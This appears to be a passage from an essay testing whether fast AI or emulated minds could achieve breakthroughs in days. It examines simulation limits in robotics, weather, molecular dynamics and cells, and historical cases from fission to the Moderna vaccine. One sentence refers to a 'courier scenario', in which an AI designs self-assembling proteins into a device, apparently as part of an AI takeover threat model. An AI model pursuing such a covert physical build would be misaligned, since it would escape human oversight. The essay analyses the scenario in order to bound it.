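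Miller's post, *Billion Dollar Bots*, describes how hardware could be the limit. He imagines a group that spends $300 million to rent about $3 billion worth of computers for 1,000 hours. Its emulation runs at a tenth of human speed, so it gets only 100 hours of subjective time. This would prove that emulation works, but the emulation couldn't do much research. Miller expects it would then take years for emulations to become cheap enough to dominate the economy, and that governments would use those years to prepare for them or race each other.

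Present-day simulations run slower than Miller's imaginary emulation, which seems to support him. However, the brain data are even further behind than the hardware. If mapping a human brain and working out how its parts behave takes several more decades, computers may be much cheaper by the time anyone has an emulation to run. The first emulation could then run fast, or in many copies, almost immediately. The more slowly neuroscience advances compared with computing, the more plausible Shulman's sudden change becomes, although it would also happen later.

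Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about how much more efficient the first emulation could become. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could make it thousands of times more efficient without understanding it well enough to write an AI from scratch or to upgrade the emulated minds. Hanson answers that the first emulation would probably copy far more detail than it needed, so engineers could reduce the computation by leaving details out and checking that the emulation stayed sane.

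### Many minds or fast minds?

Shulman's equation measures only total researcher-years. In the example, ten million copies do 50,000 years of work, but each copy has less than two days to think. No copy has time to learn a new field, and hardly any have time to build on what another copy has found.

The same hardware could run fewer copies at higher speed. Suppose a project can afford ten million emulations at human speed, and that it can trade copies for speed without loss. However it divides the hardware, it gets about 27,000 researcher-years per day:

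| Copies | Speed | Subjective time per copy in one day | Rate of progress compared with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | Human speed | 1 day | 3,200 times |
| 10,000 | 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 100,000 times |
| 100 | 100,000 times | 274 years | 1,000,000 times |

The last column assumes that a group's progress grows with the square root of its size, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The square root is an illustration, and the true relationship probably varies between fields. But there are good reasons to expect progress to less than double. Some work can't begin until other work is finished. Different researchers pursue the same idea without knowing it, and people in larger groups spend more time keeping up with one another. Groups also tend to do the most promising projects first, so extra researchers work on less promising ones.

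Copies of a single person may be especially prone to duplicating one another's work, since they start with the same knowledge and habits of thought. Ten thousand copies of one engineer might all try the same solution first. But they would understand one another easily, and Shulman argues that their shared aims would make them unusually good at cooperating. A project could also reduce duplication by copying several hundred different people.

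Fast minds don't get experimental results any sooner, though, and 100 of them may be too few to supervise all the experiments that could run at once. A sensible project would probably use a few fast minds for theory and many slow ones for the laboratory.

### Could speed alone repeat the history of AI?

The boldest version of the argument is about AI research. The field is usually dated to 1956, which makes it about 614,000 hours old. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience that much time in 37 minutes, and one running at 1,000 times human speed would do so in just under 26 days. If progress were limited only by how fast researchers think, a group of fast minds as numerous as the people who did the original work could make gains comparable to the whole history of AI within hours or weeks.

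This is arguably too cautious, because researchers spent much of those 70 years asleep, teaching or catching up on what others had done. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year spends more than three quarters of the year away from work. A program doesn't need to sleep, and once it has learned a subject, its operators can duplicate it.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that thinking was the bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of networks of neurons in 1943, and that in 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds used vacuum tubes and motorised dials to build a network that could learn. Minds running a million times faster might have worked out much better learning methods within hours, but they would have had nothing to run them on. They could have designed modern chips, but someone would still have had to build the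 factories. Even with today's chips, each large training run takes calendar time.

Extra thinking can also yield little because there is little left to discover. For some computing problems, the best known method may already be close to the best possible one. A thousand subjective years of work on such a problem might produce only a proof that no method can do much better. There is no particular reason to think most of AI is like this, but the history of the field doesn't show how much is left to discover.

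Attempts to emulate *C. elegans* offer a more detailed test. In 1986, researchers published the worm's wiring after 15 years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed images with coloured pens. Fast minds could have saved much of that time if they had been able to view the images directly. But almost 40 years later there was still no faithful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues blame the early failures largely on missing measurements. Researchers could not use light to switch the worm's neurons on and off until 2005, and as of 2025 no large set of recordings covered at least 90 percent of its neurons.

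More thinking might still have helped. The same report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the field may be short of ideas and labour as well as data. A larger or faster group might have invented the instruments years earlier.

Once the instruments exist, collecting the data can be quick. One analysis combined recordings from 284 worms and found that highly predictive models would need almost ten times as much data as existed. At 16 minutes per recording, as in one recent experiment, recording 2,800 more worms would take about a month on a single microscope running day and night, or about a day on 31 microscopes. That excludes the time needed to raise and prepare the worms, and better predictions of neural activity would still not amount to an emulation. More microscopes wouldn't be enough for a mouse, because no existing or easily foreseeable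 instrument can record all of its roughly 70 million neurons at once at a useful speed.

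## When can a simulation replace a slow experiment?

Researchers who can't speed up a physical process may be able to simulate it instead. A simulation that runs 1,000 times faster than real time can cover a three-month experiment in just over two hours.

A high ratio can come from one fast run or from many slow runs added together. A thousand computers that each simulate a cell at real-time speed produce a thousand cell-days of data every day, but each must run for a full day before it reaches the cell's second day. Parallel runs therefore help someone who wants to try a thousand variants, but they don't help much with questions about a long chain of events in which each depends on the last.

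A simulation can replace an experiment if it meets three conditions:

1. *Someone knows the rules that govern the process.* A model that learns from data can do without explicit rules, but then it needs plenty of recorded examples.
2. *Computing the rules is cheaper than running the real process.* The cost can be in time, money or broken equipment.
3. *The model's error is smaller than the effect that researchers are looking for.* A model that is off by 20 percent can't show which of two drugs works 5 percent better.

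Walking robots meet all three, and living cells arguably meet none of them yet. Weather and molecules fall in between.

### Robots that practise in simulators

Robots usually learn to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that this takes tens of millions of interactions. On a real robot, that would mean months of continuous operation, which would wear the machine down and require someone to pick it up when it fell.

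In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in under 20 minutes. They simulated 4,096 copies at once on a single graphics processor and used every copy's experience to train the same control program. Together the copies practised for about 34 days of simulated time, roughly 2,500 times as long as the training took. But each copy practised for only 12 minutes, no faster than real time, so all of the gain came from running copies in parallel.

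The real ANYmal then climbed stairs and handled obstacles, though less reliably than in the simulator. It mapped the ground from laser scans, and errors in the map caused trouble at high speed, so the team limited it to 0.6 metres per second. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, the team had varied the friction of the simulated ground, shoved the simulated robots every ten seconds and added sensor noise based on measurements from the real machine. A program that works in thousands of slightly different simulations is more likely to work on the real robot. Walking also tolerates small errors, because the robot senses its position 50 times a second and can correct them before it falls.

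Humanoid robots are harder to balance, but in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained them to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on one graphics card. With four larger cards, they also trained a humanoid to follow recorded human movements, and the real robot performed a dance more than two minutes long.

The 15 minutes cover only the training. Engineers then test the program on the real robot, correct the simulator where it was wrong, and train again until the robot is reliable. If each hardware trial took half a day, ten rounds would take five days of trials and two and a half hours of training.

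*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* mentions robots trained in pure simulation as a case where thinking makes a test unnecessary. That is fair for the robots' practice, most of which never has to happen on hardware. But the simulations rely on the mechanics of solid bodies, which physicists have known for centuries, and engineers still had to measure things like motors and sensors, where the remaining errors came from.

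### Weather forecasts

Meteorologists can't experiment on the atmosphere, so they simulate it instead of waiting to see what it does. A physical weather model divides the air into boxes and calculates how heat, moisture and wind move between them in steps of a few simulated minutes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) takes roughly an hour on a supercomputer to produce a ten-day forecast, which is about 240 times faster than the weather itself. The forecast is a single fast run, unlike the robots' practice.

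Learned weather models are much faster than physical ones. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one, GraphCast, in *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023). It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, which is more than 14,000 times faster than the weather itself unfolds. It was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on about 90 percent of the 1,380 measures they compared. ECMWF put its own learned model into daily service in February 2025, alongside its physical one.

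GraphCast forecasts the weather from learned patterns instead of solving the equations of air flow. It was trained on 39 years of past weather to predict how conditions tend to change over six hours. ECMWF had reconstructed that past weather by combining observations with a physical model, so the one-minute forecast depends on four decades of measurements and on the slower model it competes with.

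Neither kind of model can forecast the weather on a particular day three months from now. Small errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless, usually within about two weeks. A model with a ratio of a million would produce the forecast sooner, but the forecast would still be wrong.

### How long would it take to simulate one second of a protein?

Molecular dynamics simulates matter atom by atom. The computer works out the force on every atom, moves them all forward by a tiny time step and repeats. The step has to be about one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because the fastest chemical bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds. Simulating one second of motion therefore takes a million billion steps, and no step can start until the previous one has finished.

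*Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) reported a simulation of 200,000 atoms of the metal tantalum that ran at 1.144 million steps per second, then the highest step rate on any machine, on a single chip about 21 centimetres across. A day of computing at that rate covers about 100 microseconds of simulated time. Simulating one second would take about 10,000 days, or more than 27 years, so the simulation runs at roughly one billionth of real speed.

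The main rival is Anton 3, a machine D. E. Shaw Research built specifically to simulate biological molecules. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports the same 100 microseconds of simulated time per day for a million atoms on the 512-node machine. Smaller systems can run faster. Perez and colleagues list 980,000 steps per second for 24,000 atoms, and protein simulations can often use steps of 2.5 femtoseconds, which would give about 212 microseconds per day. At that rate, simulating one second would still take almost 13 years.

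| What the computer simulates | Hardware | Simulated time per day | Calendar time for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological molecules, a million atoms | Anton 3, 512 nodes | 100 microseconds | 27 years |
| Tantalum, 200,000 atoms | One very large chip | 99 microseconds | 28 years |
| Tantalum, a small sample | One processor of the Frontier supercomputer | Under 0.3 microseconds | Over 9,000 years |
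| Biological molecules | Two Nvidia H100 graphics processors | 0.093 microseconds | 30,000 years |

The last row comes from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Molecular Dynamics Performance Guide* (2025) and is closer to what an ordinary research group can use.

According to *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023), the first protein simulation, in 1977, covered 8.8 picoseconds, and simulations in the millisecond range, about a hundred million times longer, have appeared since 2010. But Perez and colleagues find that the top speed on general-purpose computers has hardly improved since then, because processors stopped getting faster and manufacturers added more of them instead. Frontier has tens of thousands of processors and can simulate trillions of atoms, but using more processors doesn't let it follow a small sample for longer, because they would have to exchange data at every step.

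Sometimes many short runs can replace a long one. Suppose a molecule changes shape at random, once per millisecond on average. A thousand runs of one microsecond add up to a millisecond and together have about a 63 percent chance of capturing the change at least once. This works only if the change fits within a microsecond. If the molecule must go through several slow stages in order, short runs that all start from the beginning will rarely reach the last stage.

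Simulations that track every atom still can't fold typical proteins in a practical amount of time. *Non-native entanglement protein misfolding observed in all-atom simulations* studied proteins that fold into the wrong shape, including a bacterial protein with 283 amino acids, which was too large to fold this way. It used a simpler model to produce the misfolded shapes, then put the atoms back in to study how long the shapes would last.

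Computer time is scarce, too. Researchers at American non-profit institutions can use a 64-node Anton 3 in Pittsburgh for free, but they requested about 483 days on it when only 330 were available, according to the National Academies' *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time* (2026). No project could get more than 9.1 days, enough to simulate about two milliseconds of a small protein's motion at the highest rate.

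This matters for the courier scenario, in which an AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into a device. If the assembly takes a minute, simulating it atom by atom at 100 microseconds per day would take more than 1,600 years. Ordering the proteins and mixing them takes two days and a minute, so for slow molecular processes like this one, the experiment is faster than the simulation.

### Why not calculate everything exactly?

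The forces in these simulations are approximations. Atoms attract and repel one another because of their electrons, which follow the rules of quantum mechanics. Physicists have known those rules for about a century, so the first condition holds, but computing the forces exactly from them is hard.

To describe a molecule's electrons in quantum mechanics, a computer has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all of them together, because they don't have separate positions that it could list one by one. Suppose it uses a coarse grid with ten points in each direction. One electron has 1,000 possible positions, so it needs 1,000 numbers. Two electrons need a million. A water molecule has ten electrons and needs 10<sup>30</sup>, far more than all the computers in the world could store. Every extra electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so faster computers barely help. There are more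 efficient exact methods than a grid, but in general the computing resources they need also grow exponentially.

Researchers therefore give something up, and what they can afford to lose depends on the question:

- *Density functional theory* replaces the table of arrangements with the average density of electrons at each point in space. The standard version costs about eight times as much when the system doubles in size. It gives up exactness, because nobody knows the correct formula for one part of the energy and researchers have to choose an approximate one.
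- *Classical force fields* leave out the electrons and treat atoms as charged balls joined by springs. Anton uses this approach. It is fast, but the springs usually can't break, so an ordinary force field can't simulate a chemical reaction.
- *Learned force models* train a neural network on quantum calculations for small groups of atoms, then use it on large ones. They can come close to the accuracy of the quantum calculations they learned from, including any errors in them.
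- *Coarse-grained models* merge several atoms into one ball, and *implicit solvents* replace the individual water molecules with a smooth background. Both lose detail and can distort the timing.

The timing errors can be large. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations of RNA Stem-Loop Folding Using an Atomistic Force Field* reports that molecules change shape about 10 to 100 times faster in simulations with an implicit solvent than in experiments. Its simulated RNA folded in several microseconds, so the researchers estimated a real folding time of tens to hundreds of microseconds. They needed experimentally measured rates to make this correction.

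Learned force models have improved quickly. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day*, raised the speed of one such model from 4.7 to 149 nanoseconds of simulated time per day, using 12,000 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer. At that speed, simulating one second would still take about 18,000 years. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (October 2026) described software that uses a learned model to simulate 15.1 million atoms of diamond-structured silicon on a single consumer graphics card. It handles 142 million atom-steps per second, or about nine steps per second for the whole system. With one-femtosecond steps, that is less than a nanosecond per day.

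### Predicting a protein's shape without simulating it

A program can predict a protein's structure without simulating how it folds, which would take too many femtosecond steps to compute. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, compares the protein's sequence of amino acids with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from known structures to predict the positions of the atoms.

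The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists started in 1971. The archive held well over 100,000 structures by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, and determining a single structure could take months or years of laboratory work.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape, but biologists often also want to know how the protein moves, how quickly, and what happens when a drug binds to it. Simulations can address these questions, and newer learned models address some of them. *Navigating protein landscapes with a machine-learned transferable coarse-grained model* describes a model that folded two proteins, of 54 and 73 amino acids, into the correct shapes. Both were too large for an atom-by-atom simulation to fold and unfold in a reasonable time. *AFM-Fold*, which works out a protein's shape from microscope images, used several learned models to generate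 possible shapes for one protein because a full simulation would have taken too long.

These models can fail without warning. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* finds that AlphaFold 2 gave confident but implausible answers for certain proteins with repetitive sequences. A user who relied on the program's confidence score would have missed the error. *Generative Autoencoders Coupled to Monte Carlo Simulation Allow Efficient Protein Conformation Sampling* presents another fast learned method and recommends checking its results for the folding of larger proteins against experiments or a traditional simulation.

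### Virtual cells

Anton 3 works best with 500,000 to 6 million atoms, according to *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2025). Even the simplest bacterial cell has billions, and a human cell has thousands of times more. Simulating hours of a whole cell's life therefore requires modeling reactions between molecules rather than individual atoms.

*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The model links 28 smaller models, each covering a process such as copying DNA, and uses data from more than 900 publications. Its predictions of whether the cell could survive without a particular gene were about 79 percent accurate. The *New York Times* reported that the model ran on a cluster of 128 computers and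 took nine to ten hours to simulate one cell division, about as long as the bacterium itself takes to divide.

Adding detail makes a simulation slower. *Bringing the Genetically Minimal Cell to Life on a Computer in 4D* (Thornburg et al., 2025) simulates the full cell cycle of an even simpler bacterium, one with an artificially reduced genome, and tracks where its molecules are in the cell. The cycle takes less than two hours in the living cell but days to compute. The model reproduces the cell's doubling time and several other measurements, but many of its parameters come from laboratory data.

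Nobody knows enough of the rules to build such a model of a human cell, so researchers instead train neural networks on measurements of gene activity to predict what a cell will do if someone switches off a gene or adds a drug. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven of these networks in *Deep-Learning-Based Gene Perturbation Effect Prediction Does Not Yet Outperform Simple Linear Baselines* (2025). None predicted the effect of changing two genes at once better than the simplest comparison method, which added up the effects of changing each gene separately.

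That result may not last. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released State, a model trained on data from well over 200 million cells, and reported that it outperformed simple baselines. But predicting gene activity soon after a change is still far from predicting whether a patient's tumour will shrink. These models produce predictions in seconds, but they are limited by their errors, which are often larger than the effects biologists care about.

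### Does checking a model take as long as the experiment?

If Kelly is right that people can check a simulation only at the pace of the process it models, then a model of a disease that unfolds over ten years takes at least ten years to check, and running the simulation quickly saves no time.

Building a model often saves no time if it is used to answer only one question, but it usually does if it is used to answer forty. Suppose each experiment in a field takes three months, and building and checking a model takes three years. Someone with a single question would get an answer sooner by doing the experiment. Someone with 40 questions, each depending on the last answer, would need ten years of experiments, or three years plus a few days of computing. The two methods take about the same time for twelve questions. One reader made a similar argument in reply to Kelly, saying that once a model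 contains enough of reality, experimenting on it becomes a kind of thinking.

Researchers can also check a model against measurements that already exist. It takes ten days to see whether today's ten-day forecast was right, but GraphCast's developers could test it on thousands of past forecasts at once, using weather it hadn't trained on. AlphaFold 2's best-known test was a 2020 competition that used protein structures laboratories had determined but not yet published. In both cases, other people had already done the slow work of measurement. Kelly's objection still applies fully where no such measurements exist, as with a new kind of drug whose side effects take ten years to appear.

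However, the checks cover only the kinds of case that someone has tested, and inventors are usually interested in other kinds. Searching for the best design makes this worse, because the search selects designs that the model overrates as well as good ones. Suppose one design in a million works, and the model passes it but also wrongly passes one in a thousand of the rest. An AI that runs a million designs through the model will find about 1,000 false leads and one real one. A laboratory could never test all million designs, but it can test these 1,001 side by side. The test still takes as long as it would for one candidate, and the laboratory has to repeat it for each part if the device has several parts that each depend on the last.

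## Which discoveries and inventions have been made in days or hours?

The fourth premise of the argument against days is that no past breakthrough went from idea to use within days. Seven cases from the last 130 years help test this premise. Six are famous for their speed, and the seventh, penicillin, was slow and is included for comparison. Some of the dates come from *Fast*, an online list of quick projects by Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

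| Case | Earlier work | Idea | Test | Construction | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Nearly 5 years of uranium experiments | 5 days | 12 days | Almost 4 years, to the first reactor | 6½ years after the discovery, as a bomb |
| X-rays | Over 12 years with suitable tubes | One evening | 6 weeks | None needed | 4 weeks after the first press report |
| Git (software) | 3 years with a similar program | 4 days, with test and construction | Same 4 days | Same 4 days | 13 days later |
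| Apollo 13 adapter | Years of spacecraft engineering | About a day and a half, with test | Same day and a half | About an hour | At once |
| P-80 jet fighter | 6 years of running jet engines | 143 days, with construction | Nearly 8 weeks to first flight, then a year of trials | Same 143 days | From 1945 |
| Moderna vaccine | Over 15 years of research | 3 days | 8 months | 25 days, for the first batch | A month after the first trial result |
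| Penicillin | Decades of bacteriology | 11 years until a team pursued it as a drug | 1 day in mice | About 3 years | From 1944 |

The work leading up to these discoveries and inventions took years in every case, but the ideas themselves often came within days. Testing also took only days when the effect showed up at once, as it did with fission and with penicillin in mice. Construction took days only when people were writing software or already had the parts. Among new physical products, Moderna's vaccine came closest to being built that quickly, and the company already had equipment for making similar vaccines. People began using some of these inventions within days of having a working version, but never a new physical product on a large scale.

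Of the cases in this section, only Git and the Apollo 13 adapter went from idea to use in under three weeks. Git is software, and the adapter fitted an existing filter to an existing hose. The argument against progress in days is about experimental discoveries and new physical technologies, and Git and the adapter are neither. X-rays are harder to reconcile with that argument because they were an experimental discovery.

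### Fission

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and found several kinds of radioactivity that they couldn't fully explain. Fermi thought he had made elements heavier than uranium, and almost everyone believed him. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, explains that physicists assumed a neutron could knock nothing larger than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. According to the theory they relied on, an even split of uranium was 10<sup>453</sup> times less likely than the release of an alpha particle.

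In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, which has 56 protons to uranium's 92. On 19 December Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with them until she had to flee Nazi Germany in July.

Meitner spent Christmas in Sweden with her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist. Walking in the snow, probably on 24 December, they pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the drop together, while the electric repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. They worked out that in uranium the two almost cancel, so an extra neutron could make the drop wobble, narrow in the middle and split. The halves would fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy, an enormous amount for one nucleus.

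Meitner worked out where that energy could come from. She remembered a formula for nuclear masses, which implied that the two halves together weighed less than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass. By Einstein's equation E = mc², that difference in mass is also equivalent to about 200 million electronvolts.

Frisch returned to Copenhagen on 1 January 1939. In the early hours of 13 January he detected the fragments as large electrical pulses in "a simple ionization chamber", a gas-filled detector (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *Nuclear Fission*). He and Meitner submitted their explanation and his measurements on 16 January. The explanation, *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939), appeared on 11 February. A group at Columbia University in New York saw the effect on 25 January, before the paper appeared.

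Frisch detected the pulses 25 days after Hahn's letter. He could work so quickly because the equipment was simple and the predicted effect was too large to miss.

The test could have come much earlier. Pearson says it was no harder to do in 1935 than in 1939. In September 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack had suggested that the uranium nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, and Fermi knew of this. He did nearly the same experiment as Frisch, but he wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil to block stray alpha particles, and the foil stopped the fragments too. Other groups apparently saw the pulses and blamed their electronics. In 1936 Strassmann thought he had found barium, and Meitner told him to throw the result away.

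Physicists therefore lost several years mainly to a wrong assumption. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that better reasoning can often replace waiting, since the information about nuclear energies that Fermi needed was already available. But Noddack's suggestion is easy to pick out now that we know she was right. Segrè (1989), in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, also gives much of the credit to the skill of the chemists. He had worked in Fermi's group, so he knew how confusing the measurements were.

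Construction was much slower. Fermi's first reactor ran in December 1942, and the first bombs exploded in the summer of 1945. Besides knowing how a nucleus splits, builders needed tonnes of very pure material for the reactor and enormous factories to produce the explosive for the bombs.

### X-rays

On 8 November 1895, the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting in the dark in Würzburg with a cathode-ray tube, a glass tube that carries an electric current through a near-vacuum. He had covered the tube with light-proof cardboard, but a fluorescent screen nearby began to glow. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, he spent the next six weeks investigating the invisible rays responsible.

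*Spectacular rediscovery of the original prints of radiographs Roentgen sent to Lorentz* (Zonneveld, 2020) describes how news of X-rays spread. Röntgen photographed the bones of his wife's hand on 22 December 1895 and posted prints to several scientists on 1 January 1896. One recipient in Vienna showed them to a young physicist whose father edited the newspaper *Die Presse*, which published the story on 5 January. *Rectification of Erroneous Chronological Dating of Three Anecdotal Events* (Monville and Dondelinger, 2024) dates the first public X-ray in Berlin to 20 January, 15 days after the newspaper story.

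Some laboratories went from their first X-ray image to a medical one within days. Frost recalls in *Notes on Early Experiments with X-Rays in the Laboratory at Dartmouth* that he tried the tubes in his college's laboratory as soon as reports of the discovery arrived by cable, before he had seen Röntgen's paper. He made his first images one Saturday evening, probably 1 February. On 3 February he X-rayed the broken forearm of a local boy, Eddie McCarthy.

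Surgeons began using X-rays almost as quickly. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada's First Medical X Ray* describes a young man in Montreal who had carried a bullet in his leg since Christmas Day because his surgeon couldn't find it by probing. The physicist John Cox X-rayed the leg on 7 February. In *Rectification*, Monville and Dondelinger (2025) find that Cox and the surgeon used X-rays to guide surgery on 7 and 8 February, and that a surgeon in Munich had used an X-ray to help remove a needle from a hand before 6 February.

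Eighty-seven days passed between Röntgen first seeing the glow and the X-ray of Eddie McCarthy's arm. Röntgen spent the first 50 on experiments and on writing his paper, which he submitted on 28 December. Most of the other 37 went on spreading the news by post and newspaper, and on other people's preparations. Nobody had to build a new kind of machine, since Frost already had the tube, induction coil, batteries and photographic plates. Early exposures could take an hour, which added little to the total. If Röntgen had X-rayed a hand in the first week and then gone to a hospital, X-rays might have gone from discovery to medical use within days.

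This makes X-rays the strongest counterexample to the fourth premise, although even they took almost three months. That speed depended on equipment that physicists had already developed for other reasons. Frost notes that one type of tube from the early 1880s was excellent at producing X-rays, and that such tubes had probably been giving them off in laboratory demonstrations for more than a dozen years before anyone noticed.

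The speed also depended on doctors using X-rays without first testing their safety. The Scientist's *The First X-Ray, 1895* describes a test of an 1890s machine that gave a hand 1,500 times today's dose. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, died in 1904 of cancer caused by his exposure. Doctors could see a broken bone at once, but a safety trial would have taken years because some of the harm was slow to appear.

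### Git and the Apollo 13 adapter

Git tracks changes to computer files, so that many programmers can work on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, began writing Git in April 2005 after the Linux developers lost free use of BitKeeper, a commercial program that did the same job. Collison dates the start to 3 April. Four days later Torvalds was using Git to manage its own code, and on 20 April he used it to release a test version of Linux.

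Torvalds could test each change to the program within seconds, on real files, and mistakes did little harm. After three years with BitKeeper, he also knew what he wanted from a replacement. Once it worked, other developers could download it, so nothing had to be manufactured. They needed a replacement urgently enough to accept an unfinished program, and version 1.0 didn't come out until December.

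The Apollo 13 adapter was a physical device developed in even less time. On 13 April 1970 an explosion crippled the spacecraft on its way to the Moon, and the three astronauts took refuge in the lunar module. The module had enough lithium hydroxide canisters to remove carbon dioxide from the air for two men for about two days, but the crew needed more than three days to get home. The main cabin had spare canisters, but they were square and the lunar module's openings were round.

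Engineers in Houston designed an adapter from items on board, including plastic bags, cardboard, spacesuit hoses and tape. They tested it on the ground and had the instructions radioed to the crew. The astronauts assembled it in about an hour on 15 April, roughly a day and a half after the explosion, and the carbon dioxide level fell.

The engineers didn't have to discover or manufacture anything. They knew the canisters worked, had similar materials to practise with, and could measure quickly whether the adapter removed carbon dioxide. They also had good reason to skip the usual months of paperwork. An adapter that leaked a little or lasted only a week would have been good enough.

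### The P-80

The P-80 Shooting Star was the first jet fighter the US Air Force used. Kelly Johnson's team at Lockheed designed and delivered the prototype in 143 days, according to Collison. A wartime contract let the small team work in its own shop, with its own machinists and much less paperwork than usual. The team also didn't have to invent a jet engine, because the first ones had run in 1937 and Britain supplied one for the prototype.

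Lockheed delivered the aircraft in November 1943, but it didn't fly until January. During a ground test, its air intakes collapsed and ruined the engine, and the team had to wait for a replacement from Britain. Trials continued through 1944, and in October a P-80 crashed after its fuel pump failed, killing the test pilot Milo Burcham. The air force began to receive production aircraft in 1945.

A team that thought 1,000 times faster might have finished the drawings in minutes and perhaps foreseen the weak intakes. It would still have had to cut and join the metal, ship the engine and fly the aircraft. The 143 days include both design and construction, so they don't show how much time faster thinking would have saved.

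### Why a vaccine designed in three days took eleven months

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 10 January 2020. According to Collison's dates, Moderna finalised its vaccine's sequence three days later. An mRNA vaccine like Moderna's gives the body's cells instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, which the immune system then learns to recognise. To make a vaccine against a new virus, designers can keep most of the technology and change the instructions.

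The three days covered only the final step of work that had taken many years. By 2005 researchers had found a chemical change that made the immune system react less strongly to the RNA itself. Others developed the tiny fat particles that carry the RNA into cells. While studying MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, researchers had learned how to hold the key protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize.

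Moderna made its first batch by 7 February and shipped it on 24 February, and the first volunteer received an injection on 16 March. A large trial began on 27 July. On 16 November Moderna announced that the vaccine was 94.5 percent effective, and US regulators authorised emergency use on 18 December. The whole process took 343 days, and the design took less than 1 percent of that time.

Collison counts 266 days of "clinical trials and regulatory coordination" between shipping and the November announcement, without separating the two. The trial dates allow a rough division of the 277 days between the first injection and authorisation:

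| What took the time | Days |
|---|---|
| Two doses 28 days apart and 14 days for the immune response, in the first trial and again in the large one | 84 |
| Recruiting volunteers for the large trial and waiting for enough of them to fall ill | 70 |
| Other work between the first injection and the large trial | 91 |
| First effectiveness result to authorisation | 32 |

Biology determines the time in the first row, while the time in the second depends mainly on the infection rate and the size of the trial. Moderna had planned its first analysis for when 53 volunteers had caught COVID-19, but infections in the United States were rising so fast that the November result came from 95 cases, 90 of them among volunteers who had received a placebo. Once everyone had joined and received both doses, a trial with three times as many volunteers would have reached a given number of cases in roughly a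 third of the time.

The last two rows cover 123 days and include most of the procedure, such as approvals, planning and review. But the 91 days also include choosing a dose, checking early volunteers for side effects and preparing enough vaccine, and some of the last 32 days were spent watching for side effects. So procedure accounts for less than 123 of the 277 days, and skipping all of it would have been unsafe.

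People had already removed much of the usual delay. The US government paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and regulators gave the vaccines priority. Later trials began before earlier ones had finished.

Without the time in the last two rows, the total would have been 154 days instead of 277. Giving up the separate first trial would have saved another 42 days, leaving 112. Researchers might have saved most of the 70 days of recruiting and waiting by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but there was no reliable treatment for anyone who became seriously ill. Even with deliberate infection, the two doses and the immune response would have taken six weeks, followed by perhaps two weeks to see who got ill. A single-dose vaccine could have been quicker, but probably not by enough to finish in days.

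The Moderna vaccine that regulators authorised had the same sequence the company had settled on in January. Someone who had skipped the trials and started vaccinating people in February would have been right about this vaccine, but nobody could reliably tell before the trials which designs would succeed. The German company CureVac also used mRNA, and its first COVID-19 vaccine was only about 48 percent effective in its large trial. Merck dropped two candidates of other kinds after their first trials showed weak immune responses.

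### Penicillin

In London in September 1928, the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and that the bacteria around it had died. He named the active substance penicillin and published his findings in 1929. He injected it into healthy animals and saw no harm, but he didn't try to cure an infected one. Penicillin was hard to purify and broke down easily, and Fleming mostly moved on to other work.

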